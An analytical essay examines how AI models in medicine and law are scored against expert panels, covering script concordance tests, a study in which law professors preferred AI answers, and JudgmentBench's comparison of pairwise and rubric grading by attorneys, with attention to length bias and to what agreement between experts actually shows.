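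Supporters of the method think a score should reflect disagreement within the panel. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance* describes concordance scoring as reflecting the variety and probabilistic nature of clinical practice. On this view, a doctor who agrees with three out of ten experts has given a reasonable answer and deserves partial credit. That is a fair defence of partial credit for 0 on the X-ray question, but a weaker one where the experts contradict each other. Fournier and colleagues describe the link between close agreement and the best use of information as an inference. In a follow-up letter, *Script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2014) insisted that strong inferences about examinees need stronger evidence.

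Some later tests avoid part of the problem. *Teaching clinical reasoning skills using an online team-based learning method*, a study of orthopaedic residents in Pakistan, used only three responses (less likely, no change, more likely) and had ten senior doctors settle on a single answer to each question. Test-takers have no extreme responses to avoid, and contradictory answers can't both earn credit. But the three-point scale would also hide the fault in the note about the X-ray, because "slightly less likely" and "practically excluded" would both be recorded as "less likely".

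### Newer models and a key that three physicians settled

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) keeps the five-point scale but replaces the panel's vote with an agreed answer. Emergency physicians used real hospital notes to write 194 cases, each with three to five possible diagnoses. After each new fact, the test-taker scores how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis and ranks the whole list again. Two other physicians independently scored all 787 items, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, so the third helped decide nearly half of the answer key.

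Mehandru and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted form of kappa, in which the penalty grows with the distance between two scores. The penalty for answering −2 is a quarter as large when the key has −1 as when it has +2. In the X-ray example, the usual SCT formula would take away 83% of the credit for the same small overstatement. Always answering 0 beat most examinees in Lineberry and colleagues' data, but a model that did so here would get a weighted kappa of zero, because its answers would match the key no better than chance.

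Reasoning models still had no advantage when the end-of-scale penalty was softened. GPT-5.2 had a weighted kappa of 0.677 in ordinary mode and 0.676 in thinking mode. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranking of the diagnoses agreed slightly but significantly less with the physicians' in thinking mode. Seven of the eight models fell between 0.652 and 0.691, too close together to rank with much confidence.

The models' final rankings of the diagnoses matched the key less closely than the two physicians' rankings matched each other. The physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.766, while the best model's correlation with the key was 0.634. When GPT-5.2 also received physicians' written reasons for each step, its correlation rose to 0.842. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that models may have the medical knowledge but fail to update their beliefs properly. But the reasons also showed how physicians had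 interpreted the evidence, so closer agreement with a key made by physicians was to be expected. The researchers acknowledge that the reasons may have helped partly by pointing the model to the most relevant diagnosis.

In one example from Mehandru and colleagues, GPT-5.2 reached the right final diagnosis but changed its beliefs along the way in directions the physicians did not. They call this incorrect intermediate reasoning, and it may well be, but the only evidence is that the physicians answered differently.

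### When the panel is wrong

For some SCT questions there is an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose the man with chest pain has a 20% chance of dissection before the X-ray, and that X-rays look normal in 30% of patients with dissection and 90% of similar patients without it. After a normal X-ray, the chance is

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.78 = 8%

So dissection is now less likely, but still far too likely to ignore. Even given these figures, two physicians could disagree about whether a fall from 20% to 8% counts as "less likely" or "much less likely". Some of the spread in a panel's answers may therefore come from differences in how its members read the scale.

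Experts can also misjudge the medicine. In the probability test that Brodeur and colleagues used, clinicians and o1-preview both greatly overestimated the chance of a urinary infection after a positive test. A panel of such clinicians would probably make +2 the best answer to an SCT question about the same patient. A model that gave the test result little weight would be closer to the truth but lose points, while o1-preview would probably have made the same mistake as the panel and received full credit.

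Doctors may thus have an advantage over models on SCT that does not come from better judgement, since they trained in the same profession as the panel and share its mistakes as well as its knowledge. However, models that could match students on several of McCoy and colleagues' examinations could not match senior residents or attendings, which implies that agreement with a panel grows with clinical experience. That would be surprising if the panels' answers were arbitrary. Agreement could grow because doctors learn better judgement, or because they learn a common professional standard, including its mistakes, of the kind that researchers also claim for lawyers.

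Researchers often use expert opinion because they have no better standard. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) relied on agreement between pairs of specialists because no single gold standard covered its mix of hospital patients. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used 13 geriatricians' answers as its answer key, states that its scores reflect agreement with expert opinion, not an external standard.

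The same kind of key is used outside medicine. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a test in which models rate the quality of arguments and are scored on how closely their ratings correlate with the average of human experts' ratings. The test's designers estimate from the agreement between raters that the best achievable correlation is about 0.85. A model with better judgement than the experts could score below that ceiling because it disagreed with them where they were wrong, and its score alone would not distinguish it from a weaker model.

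Changing the expert can also change how models rank. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with two clinicians, O and G, who had rated the same AI responses as appropriate or not. Grok 4.3 agreed most with both clinicians. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked second for agreement with O (kappa 0.43) but last with G (0.27), while GPT-5.5 agreed more with G (0.40) than with O (0.26). The confidence intervals are wide, so the exact order is uncertain. Even on the 31 responses that all four judges called appropriate, O agreed 74% of the time and G 84%.

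## Law professors choosing between AI answers and colleagues' answers

A panel of experts can compare a model's answers with those of its own members and choose between them, without settling the answers in advance as script concordance tests require. This suits a field like law, where two opposing answers may both be good. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison with sixteen US professors who teach contract law. The professors chose the AI answer about three times out of four. Salinas and colleagues conclude that language models can meet an unwritten professional standard that experts share.

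The professors all use the same casebook. Each submitted eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40, ten in each of four categories:

| Category | What a question asks for | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: case or code | What a case or statute says | Why did a court treat a shop's second advertisement as an offer, but not its first? |
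| Recall: doctrine | An explanation of a legal concept | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? |
| Hypotheticals | The law applied to new facts | Can the sponsor of a swimming race withdraw the prize when the swimmers are halfway? |
| Policy | The reasons for a rule | Why does contract law disfavour punitive damages? |

The professors also labelled their questions, and 24 of the 40 carried the label "clear answer".

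Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research where possible. Two Google AI systems answered the same 40 questions. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. The other was NotebookLM, a tool that runs largely on the same model and could consult the casebook. The researchers told both to answer like a professor in office hours, in about 90 words.

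In the last stage, each professor saw a question with two unsigned answers and picked the one they would rather give a student. The answers came either from a colleague and an AI system or from two different AI systems. Professors never judged their own answers and could not declare a tie, but they could flag an answer as poor enough to hinder learning. They made 2,918 choices, and in trial runs each choice took about 45 seconds.

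The judges' instructions listed doctrinal accuracy alongside clarity and usefulness for teaching, then said to "ultimately go with your holistic judgment". Judges were not asked to grade correctness itself, so one who preferred a clear answer with a small legal error to a correct but cryptic one was following the instructions.

The judges knew the purpose of the study, and they seem to be among its authors, who include sixteen people from fourteen law schools outside Stanford. They did not know who had written which answer. Salinas and colleagues don't report asking them to guess, as Brodeur and colleagues asked their graders to do, so it is unclear how well the blinding worked.

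### What the professors chose

| | AI systems | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other side | 75.33% | 24.67% |
| Lowest and highest win rate | 74.75% and 75.92% | 2.96% and 51.15% |
| Average rate of harm flags | 3.53% | 12.06% |
| Lowest and highest rate of harm flags | 3.41% and 3.64% | 1.00% and 39.75% |

All sixteen judges chose AI answers more often than colleagues' answers. The lowest rate for any judge was 56%, and the median was 75.81%.

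Win rates also varied little by type of question. Gemini won 74.24% of comparisons on hypotheticals and 77.17% on questions about cases and code, with the other two categories in between. NotebookLM's lowest and highest rates were in the same two categories, at 72.69% and 76.80%.

The professors differed far more from each other than the two AI systems did. One professor almost never won, while the best won about half the time. The 75% figure therefore compares the models with the average professor's quick answer, and a student who could choose the best professor would have done about as well as with a model. Unfamiliarity with the topics probably doesn't explain the results, which barely changed when the researchers excluded the 14 of 153 answers whose writers didn't teach the topic or had needed to look something up. But all 153 answers were written quickly, and professors with an hour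 and a library might have written better ones.

The harm flags are the study's closest measure of errors. An answer's rate is the share of its judges who flagged it. Judges could flag an answer for seriously misstating the law, but also for being muddled or unhelpful without saying anything false, and they would not flag an error they missed. Professors flagged colleagues' answers over three times as often as AI answers, which favours the models, but the flag rate does not measure how often answers contained legal mistakes.

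### Seven features of the text

An obvious objection is that the models won on style. Salinas and colleagues tested this by measuring seven features of each answer from its words and sentence structure, without considering its meaning. For each comparison they calculated how far the two answers differed on each feature. They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts those differences into a predicted chance of winning:

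log(chance of winning / chance of losing) = b₁ × difference in length + b₂ × difference in reading ease + …

Each weight *b* shows how strongly a feature was associated with an answer being chosen. The last column below converts *b* into the chance that an answer would be chosen over another if it were one standard deviation higher on that feature and the two were otherwise equal.

| Feature | Weight | Chance of winning |
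|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.634 | 65% |
| Confident tone | 0.060 | 51% |
| Nuance in the reasoning | 0.018 | 50% |
| Structure | −0.006 | 50% |
| References to legal authority | −0.058 | 49% |
| Reading ease | −0.262 | 43% |
| Support for the learner, such as questions | −0.371 | 41% |

Law professors were more likely to choose longer answers and less likely to choose answers that were easier to read or more supportive of the learner. The weights for the other four features were too small to distinguish from zero.

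The researchers then sorted the comparisons between AI systems and professors into ten groups by the predicted chance of an AI win. The AI systems generally won more often than predicted from the features, and the gap was largest in the group with the lowest predicted chance. Salinas and colleagues infer that the part of the advantage the features don't explain plausibly comes from content.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the rest includes everything the seven features don't capture. Here are three invented answers to the question about the swimming race:

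- "Yes, the winner gets the prize. The swimmers began the performance you asked for when they dived in, so under section 45 of the Restatement you can no longer revoke."
- "No, the winner gets nothing. The swimmers had not finished the performance you asked for when you shouted, so under section 45 of the Restatement you can still revoke."
- "Picture yourself halfway to the island when the sponsor calls off the prize. Section 45 of the Restatement protects you, because it is too late to revoke once you have started to swim."

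The Restatement is an influential summary of US contract law, and section 45 protects people who have begun a performance that an offer invited. The "yes" answer is therefore right and the "no" answer wrong, but they would score almost the same on all seven features. The answer that starts with "Picture yourself" makes the same legal point as the "yes" answer more vividly, and none of the features measures vividness. A professor could reject the "no" answer because of its substance or prefer the vivid answer to the plain "yes" because of its style, and both choices would count towards the part of the advantage that the features don't explain.

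The part of the professors' choices that the features explain is not purely about style either. A longer answer may win because it mentions an exception that the shorter one left out. Salinas and colleagues warn that the weights do not show what caused a choice.

The researchers usually limited the models' answers to 50 to 108 words, a range based on the middle half of the professors' own sample answers. About a quarter of those samples were therefore shorter than the models' minimum. If the professors' answers in the contest were similar, the models won some comparisons against answers of only a sentence or two. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites evidence that law graders give higher marks to answers that are longer or use more legal jargon.

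The weight on reading ease shows that professors tended to choose text that was harder to read, as measured by the Flesch score, which depends on the length of words and sentences. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that professors fall for smooth prose. Precise legal terms would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for writing that sounds like a lawyer's. A more direct test would put every answer into one uniform style before judging, as Xu and colleagues did with case analyses by doctors and models.

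### How much agreement shows a shared standard

The other defence concerns how much the professors agreed with each other. If each followed personal taste, they should agree only as much as their shared preference for AI answers would predict. Agreement beyond that would suggest a shared standard.

Two judges who both usually prefer the AI answer must agree some of the time. Suppose each chooses the AI answer in 75 of the same 100 comparisons and the colleague's answer in the other 25. Even if they never choose the colleague's answer in the same comparison, they disagree in only 50 comparisons and agree in the other 50. In general, if both choose the AI answer with frequency *p*, they agree in at least a fraction |1 − 2*p*| of comparisons.

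Salinas and colleagues apply this bound to each pair of answers separately. For a pair that *K* judges saw, of whom *c* chose the AI answer, they calculate

observed agreement = 1 − 2*c*(*K* − *c*) / (*K*(*K* − 1))

lower bound = |1 − 2*c*/*K*|

The observed agreement is the share of all possible pairs of judges who made the same choice. The researchers averaged both quantities for each question, using only comparisons between Gemini and a professor. Mean agreement was about 77% for policy questions, 68% for cases and code, and 65% for both hypotheticals and doctrine. Agreement tended to be well above the bound, which the researchers take as evidence of a shared standard.

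The test has a flaw. Once the votes on a pair of answers are known, both quantities follow from the split, and the observed agreement can never be lower than the bound. Across the study, each pair had just under four judges on average. With four judges, these are the possible results:

| Votes | Observed agreement | Lower bound | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
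| 2 to 2 | 33% | 0% | 33 points |

With four judges, agreement exceeds the bound only when they split two against two, which is when they disagree most. With more judges, other splits can also exceed it, but only if at least two judges side with each answer. Four judges who tossed coins would appear to share a standard by this test, because they would agree 50% of the time on average, compared with an average bound of 37.5%.

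A fairer baseline is the chance agreement used to calculate kappa. Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons, so two judges who chose independently with that leaning would agree on 0.759 × 0.759 + 0.241 × 0.241 = 63% of them. Here is the same calculation by category, which is rough because the published agreement figures are rounded averages:

| Category | Observed agreement | Expected from independent choices |
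|---|---|---|
| Policy | 77% | 62–65% |
| Recall: case or code | 68% | 65% |
| Hypotheticals | 65% | 62% |
| Recall: doctrine | 65% | 62–65% |

On this baseline, judges still clearly agreed on policy questions beyond their shared preference for AI answers, equivalent to a kappa of a little under 0.4. In the other three categories, kappa would be 0.1 or less. The ban on ties probably lowered all four figures, since judges had to choose even when two answers seemed equally good.

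The lower bound doesn't prove that the professors share a standard, but other results in the study show that they recognised some of the same answers as good or bad. Judges were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's when the other judges had also favoured that answer. The professors' win rates also ranged from 3% to 51%, a spread that would be very unlikely if judges had been choosing by unrelated personal tastes.

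### A standard or a taste

The professors agreed, but it is still unclear what they were agreeing about. These sixteen had a lot in common. They taught the same course from the same book, and 38% worked at the fourteen highest-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of the sixty professors the researchers invited.

The professors agreed most on the policy questions, although only one of those ten was labeled as having a "clear answer", compared with 23 of the 30 others. This suggests that their agreement was not mainly about correctness, because then it should have been highest on questions with one right answer. It probably wasn't because both answers to an easy question were often correct, which left only small differences to choose between. Three-minute answers about policy may have varied more in how much of the argument they covered.

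This doesn't contradict Salinas and colleagues, who say that quality in law often means weighing reasons well rather than reaching a particular result. But such a professional standard includes habits of expression as well as judgement, and their data can't separate the two.

Two other findings suggest that the professors chose the AI answers for their substance. They also preferred the AI answers on questions with a clear answer, and the researchers found no significant differences between the question labels. A contracts professor is most likely to notice a false statement of law on questions with a clear answer, so the AI systems' advantage should have shrunk there if they had been winning with well-written but wrong answers. It did not, which makes it unlikely that their answers were full of obvious errors. This is weaker evidence that the AI answers were more accurate than those written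 by professors, because a judge who sees two correct answers has to choose between them for some other reason.

Stronger instructors were also no less likely than weaker ones to choose the AI answer. Salinas and colleagues checked this because models might produce answers that satisfy an average professor but not an outstanding one. They measured an instructor's strength by how often that instructor's own answers had won. With only sixteen instructors judging, they could have missed a moderate difference. The measure is also circular as a test of whether style influenced the choices, because if professors reward a certain way of writing, the "strong" instructors will be those who write that way, and they will probably like it in others' answers.

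The researchers then used a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, as a judge to extend the comparison to nine more AI systems. They first tested it by removing one professor's votes at a time and comparing its choices with the majority of the remaining professors. Maverick matched that majority about as often as the most typical professor did. It then judged 42,652 pairs of answers and ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first.

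The majority usually favoured the AI answer, so a judge that always picked the AI would also have agreed with the majority on most comparisons between a model and a professor. Maverick's success therefore does not show that it can tell a sound answer from an unsound one. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges tend to favour long answers and models from their own family, and they trust the overall pattern more than the exact ranking of the models.

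### What a check of legal accuracy would add

Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes the result as better performance, but the study measured which answers professors preferred. Wally Boston's commentary, *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, calls the result provocative but interprets it more narrowly, as a finding about short answers to students' questions rather than proof that AI understands law.

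Specialists with time and sources could check the answers, at least on the 24 questions with a clear answer. In one of these, the answer is a dollar amount. A buyer agrees to pay $35,000 for an imported car and then backs out. The dealer pays $500 to list the car on an auction site and sells it there for $30,000. Under the usual rule for a seller who resells, the dealer can recover the $5,000 difference in price plus the listing fee, for a total of $5,500. The question also mentions that the new buyer promptly resold the car for $40,000, which may lead someone to the wrong calculation. A judge comparing two fluent paragraphs in 45 seconds might not notice that one left out the fee.

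With accuracy scores for each answer, the researchers could look at the comparisons in which only one answer was right. The invented figures below show two groups of professors who both choose the AI answer in 75 of 100 comparisons:

| Accuracy of the pair | Comparisons | AI chosen by careful checkers | AI chosen by readers swayed by style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 54 | 52 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 19 | 15 |
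| Only the colleague right | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

The careful checkers choose the right answer in 27 of the 30 comparisons where the two answers differ in accuracy, and the others do so in 17. Both groups produce the same win rate, so we can't tell from Salinas and colleagues' 75.33% which group their judges resemble.

An earlier study of the same setting, by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and three other law professors, examined the accuracy of AI answers, which is described in TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?* as the critical challenge. According to *Inside OpenAI’s Plan to Embed ChatGPT Into College Students’ Lives* (2025), the professors gave a patent law casebook to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked dozens of questions based on it. All three models made "significant" legal errors that could be "harmful for learning". Patent law may be harder than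 first-year contracts, and the models were older, so the two studies can both be right. Salinas and colleagues attribute such differences to the task and the method of evaluation, and note that their own study measured preference between two plausible answers.

Checking answers against a key can also reveal errors that sound authoritative. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law, where an amendment had changed when courts must enforce a contract. Meta AI often applied the old rule, but its average confidence was 9.1 out of 10. Its rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7%, versus 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

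There is also some direct evidence that legal experts' opinions of an explanation do not always match its correctness. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025) gave models true-or-false questions from the qualifying examination for European patent attorneys. The questions had official answers, and patent professionals separately assessed the models' written justifications. The professionals valued clarity and legal rationale more than whether the answer was right. This was partly what the task called for, since they were evaluating justifications, but it means their approval could not have replaced the official answers.

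## Attorneys grading the same work by checklist and by comparison

People who grade the same piece of legal writing often give it very different marks. Nagl's review of legal grading discusses Klein and Hart's *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The essays were 80 students' answers to one contracts question, collected from 16 law schools. A single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.58, so a little over half of the variation in grades came from differences between essays that the professors agreed on.

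A more recent German experiment also found wide gaps between graders. In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note*, Hufeld had 23 graders mark 15 beginners' exam answers in administrative law, so that each answer received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a model solution but no scheme for allocating points. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale that runs to 18. One answer received grades from 4, the lowest pass, to 14. Four answers had a failing average, but 27 of their 61 grades were passes.

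The gap between the highest and lowest grades exaggerates how much two graders usually differ, because it tends to grow as more graders are added. The standard deviation of the grades for each answer averaged 1.85 points. If grades roughly follow a bell curve, two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points on average, which is still enough to decide whether a borderline student passes.

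Nagl cites evidence that legible handwriting, length and legal jargon also raise grades. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, confirmed the link with jargon, but also found higher grades for students who wrote about major issues instead of minor ones, and who argued both sides while pressing for a conclusion. Poor presentation can also hide good legal analysis. The University of Passau's *Statistiken zur KI-Korrektur im Klausurenkurs* describes a grader who gave no credit for correct points buried in overlong paragraphs.

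### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The usual remedy for disagreement is to average several graders. In Klein and Hart's study, the average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this from the reliability *r* of one grader and the number of graders *k*:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28 = 0.96

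The formula works because each professor's grade has a part shared with the other professors and an individual part. Some individual parts raise the grade and others lower it, so averaging 17 grades mostly cancels them out and cuts their variance to a seventeenth. Averaging does not shrink the shared part, whether it comes from recognising good legal analysis or from a common preference for long answers.

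Suppose, for illustration, that the 58% of variation the professors share consists of 40 points for legal quality and 18 points for an unrelated liking for length:

| Source of the variation in grades | One professor | Average of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal quality | 40% | 66% |
| Liking for length, shared by all | 18% | 30% |
| Individual habits and error | 42% | 4% |

Averaging the professors' grades makes them a better measure of quality, but it also raises the share that comes from the bias. Adding more professors would not remove the bias, because they have it in common.

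The real averages were still related to style, correlating at 0.56 with answer length and 0.25 with handwriting quality. Length is hard to interpret, since a student who spots more issues has more to write. But Klein and Hart also had two people without legal training grade the essays, and the average of their grades correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average. So someone who knew no contract law could see much of what the professors agreed on. Some of it may have been clear argument, which a layman can recognise.

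### Thirty tasks and three levels of quality

Graders may disagree less if they compare two pieces of work instead of scoring each one. Yang and colleagues tested this with JudgmentBench, a collection of 30 tasks released in May 2026. Sixteen tasks are transactional, such as drafting a checklist for a share purchase, and 14 involve litigation, such as outlining a reply brief. The tasks come from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, and experts wrote a rubric for each.

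Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, under instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. It wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level. The level in the instructions served as the answer key.

The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, some from large US firms and most from a data company's pool of practising attorneys. For each task, an attorney received one answer at each level and either scored all three against the rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Attorneys alternated between the two methods from task to task.

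| | Comparing pairs | Scoring by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |

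The last four rows pool the judgments of all the attorneys who did a task by the same method. A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled order of the three levels matches the intended one, and −1 means it is reversed. Attorneys who compared pairs came far closer to the intended order than those who used a checklist, and took less than half the time.

### How modest judgments add up

A single comparison matched the intended order only about two times in three. The near-perfect order comes from pooling, since each pair of levels on each task received between 11 and 23 choices, or 17 on average. If every choice is right with probability 0.669, independently of the others, the chance that at least 9 of 17 are right is

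P = sum over *k* from 9 to 17 of C(17, *k*) × 0.669^*k* × 0.331^(17 − *k*) = 0.93

where C(17, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* choices out of 17. The attorneys' pooled choices in fact put 82 of the 90 pairs of levels in the intended order, or 91%.

| Judgments pooled | Majority right if each is right 66.9% of the time | Majority right if each is right 54.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 54% |
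| 5 | 79% | 58% |
| 17 | 93% | 64% |

The column for 54.2% is only a rough guide to the rubric, because Yang and colleagues averaged rubric scores instead of taking a majority. The averages put 51 of the 90 pairs (57%) in the intended order, so the 13-point gap between single judgments grew to 34 points after pooling. The contrast between 0.908 and 0.150 depends on panel size as well as method, and 66.9% is the more relevant figure for anyone who plans to hire one attorney.

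The attorneys' agreement with each other was also modest. Two attorneys who compared the same two levels on the same task made the same choice 55.3% of the time. If each had independently favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would have matched 56% of the time (0.669 × 0.669 + 0.331 × 0.331). The 55.3% doesn't measure how often they would agree about the same text, because they had nearly always read different versions of the answers. But its closeness to 56% supports the calculation above, which treats the choices as independent and equally likely to be right on every task.

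### Length and the intended order

Pooling the attorneys' judgments strengthens any bias they share, just as averaging did for the professors' grades. The attorneys could have recovered the intended order by recognising better legal work or by preferring something that accompanied it, most obviously length. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones.

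Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. They kept the "excellent" answer in each pair but replaced the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the "excellent" one. The attorneys chose the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

The researchers separate the effect of length, *L*, from the effect of everything else, *Q*, by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

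- before the change: 0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703
- after the change: 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so about two thirds of the original advantage over a coin toss was associated with length. With length balanced, attorneys would choose the "excellent" answer about 57% of the time. A majority of 17 such choices would be right about 72% of the time, compared with the 93% calculated from the original comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for *Q* is wide, from 0.007 to 0.132.

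Yang and colleagues warn that this does not measure bias alone. A model that has to write more may add useful analysis, so some of the longer "intermediate" answers may have deserved to win. The size of the length gap also made little difference in the original comparisons, where attorneys favoured the higher level 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If length alone had driven their choices, this preference should have grown more with the gap.

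The results by experience raise a different doubt about the answer key. Attorneys with up to seven years in practice picked the higher level about 74% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. If the three levels differed mainly in legal quality, senior attorneys should have been at least as good at telling them apart. They may have cared less about length and thoroughness, or read less carefully. Only seven attorneys had 20 or more years of experience, so the difference may also reflect a few people's habits.

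Seven of the eight language models in the study came closer to the intended order than the attorneys did. The exception was GPT-5.4, at 59.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons, but that does not make it a better judge of legal work, because a program that always picked the longer answer would have scored about 99%.

### Polished and wrong, or plain and right

Legal correctness is not among the six qualities in the instructions. All six rise and fall together, so an "excellent" answer is meant to be deeper, clearer, more complete and more decisive than a "good" one. Attorneys could choose it for any of these reasons. The study therefore can't show which answer they would choose if the less impressive one were correct.

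An invented example shows the missing comparison. A company that is about to be bought asks whether its main supplier can end their contract. Clause 12 lets the supplier end the contract if the company "assigns" it without consent, and a definition on page 2 counts a change of ownership as an assignment.

- A three-page memo discusses whether the sale of a company is an assignment under general contract law, sets out the risks in a table, and concludes that the supplier can't terminate.
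- A two-sentence memo says that the supplier can terminate unless it consents, because the definition on page 2 covers a change of ownership.

The long memo has more depth, more nuance and a clear conclusion, but it doesn't account for the definition. An attorney who checks the contract will choose the short memo, but one who only compares the memos may well choose the long one.

The study's conditions did not favour that kind of checking. Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages. Attorneys could skim or search them, and the instructions stated that most evaluations did not require a complete reading. Attorneys took a median of under two minutes per choice, so many probably relied on the answers' descriptions of the documents. Those may be enough to recognise a thorough memo, but an attorney relying on them could easily miss that an answer had overlooked a definition.

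Yang and colleagues also tested answers with mixed profiles, which could be strong on depth but weak on precision. GPT-5.4 compared 1,500 pairs and picked the answer with the higher average profile 58% of the time, against 45% when it used the rubrics. Comparison still did better, but no attorney judged these pairs, and the researchers planted no legal errors in them.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

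The rubrics seldom separated answers of different levels. When two such answers were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three quarters of the time. Even in comparisons between "excellent" and "intermediate" answers, the excellent answer earned more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. If a criterion covers only whether a memo mentions the need for consent, a bare mention and a careful analysis earn the same point. Some rubrics also had very few criteria, and the shortest had two.

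Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the higher-level answers contained better analysis or just extra pages that added little law. Those answers were almost always longer, so the rubric's 54.2% also means that longer answers scored only slightly better than shorter ones, whereas the management rubrics in the medical studies rewarded long lists. The legal rubrics may also have been too coarse, or the attorneys too inconsistent, to measure anything well. When several attorneys scored the same answer, their agreement was moderate, at 0.442.

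Rubrics may also reduce bias in model judges. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), models scored answers against a rubric, and longer answers gained no advantage. Judges from two model families did not favour their own family's answers either, although the study had only one model from each.

### The case for a written standard

Nagl accepts that comparison ranks these answers better, but argues that a grade has to do more than rank. German examination law, the main example in the review, entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. A candidate whose answer lost 11 of 17 comparisons doesn't learn what was wrong with it, and the result would also change if the answer were compared with different ones. With a rubric, the candidate can see which criterion the grader marked as failed, cite the paragraph that meets it, and ask for the point.

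The same openness makes a rubric useful for testing whether style influenced a grade. If a grader gives the three-page memo a point for "identifies the definition of assignment," anyone can look for the definition and find it missing. A grader who only states a preference for the memo as a whole has made no such claim to check. Yang and colleagues agree that rubrics can explain why one answer is better, and suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons, not to replace them.

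Evidence suggests that a points scheme can make human graders more consistent. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of graders on a German law exam. According to Nagl's summary, the spread of their grades was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. Agreement improved, but a scheme that left out an important issue could make every grader overlook it.

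Nagl also objects that nobody had validated JudgmentBench's rubrics against graded answers, and that rubrics work best at capturing which issues an answer covers, which is how real answers differ. On 205 student answers from four US law exams, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. Having it compare answers in pairs with the rubric did not improve the results further. However, the same professors supplied the rubrics and the grades, so the rubrics were bound to help GPT-5 predict those grades. Nagl acknowledges working on rubric-based judges, which may bias the review in their favour.

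A rubric can still penalise a correct answer. In an example from Nagl, question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who gives a defensible "no" has finished the case but can earn at most 4 points out of 10. Counting those 4 points as full marks would be too generous, because the student has done less work. The examiner has to decide in advance how to score a "no", and German law does not allow graders to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong.

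Work with a fatal error can also score well under a rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had models sit the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. The exam includes writing a judgment worth up to 100 points. According to Nagl, the official committee gave three model-written judgments between 8 and 37 points and failed them for fundamental errors. A model judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. A rule that caps the score after a fundamental error might have prevented this, but nobody tested one. Because the judge was a model, the case does not show that attorneys with the same criteria would have been as lenient.

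Guha, in *LegalBench2*, starts from the opposite view, that legal work is often better or worse instead of right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two pieces is better. The benchmark therefore ranks answers by the preferences of several attorneys. This method works well for comparing two sound negotiating strategies, where no list of criteria may capture what makes one wiser. It is less suited to the supplier's contract, because the definition on page 2 settles the question regardless of what attorneys prefer.

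### Why a win in court is a poor answer key

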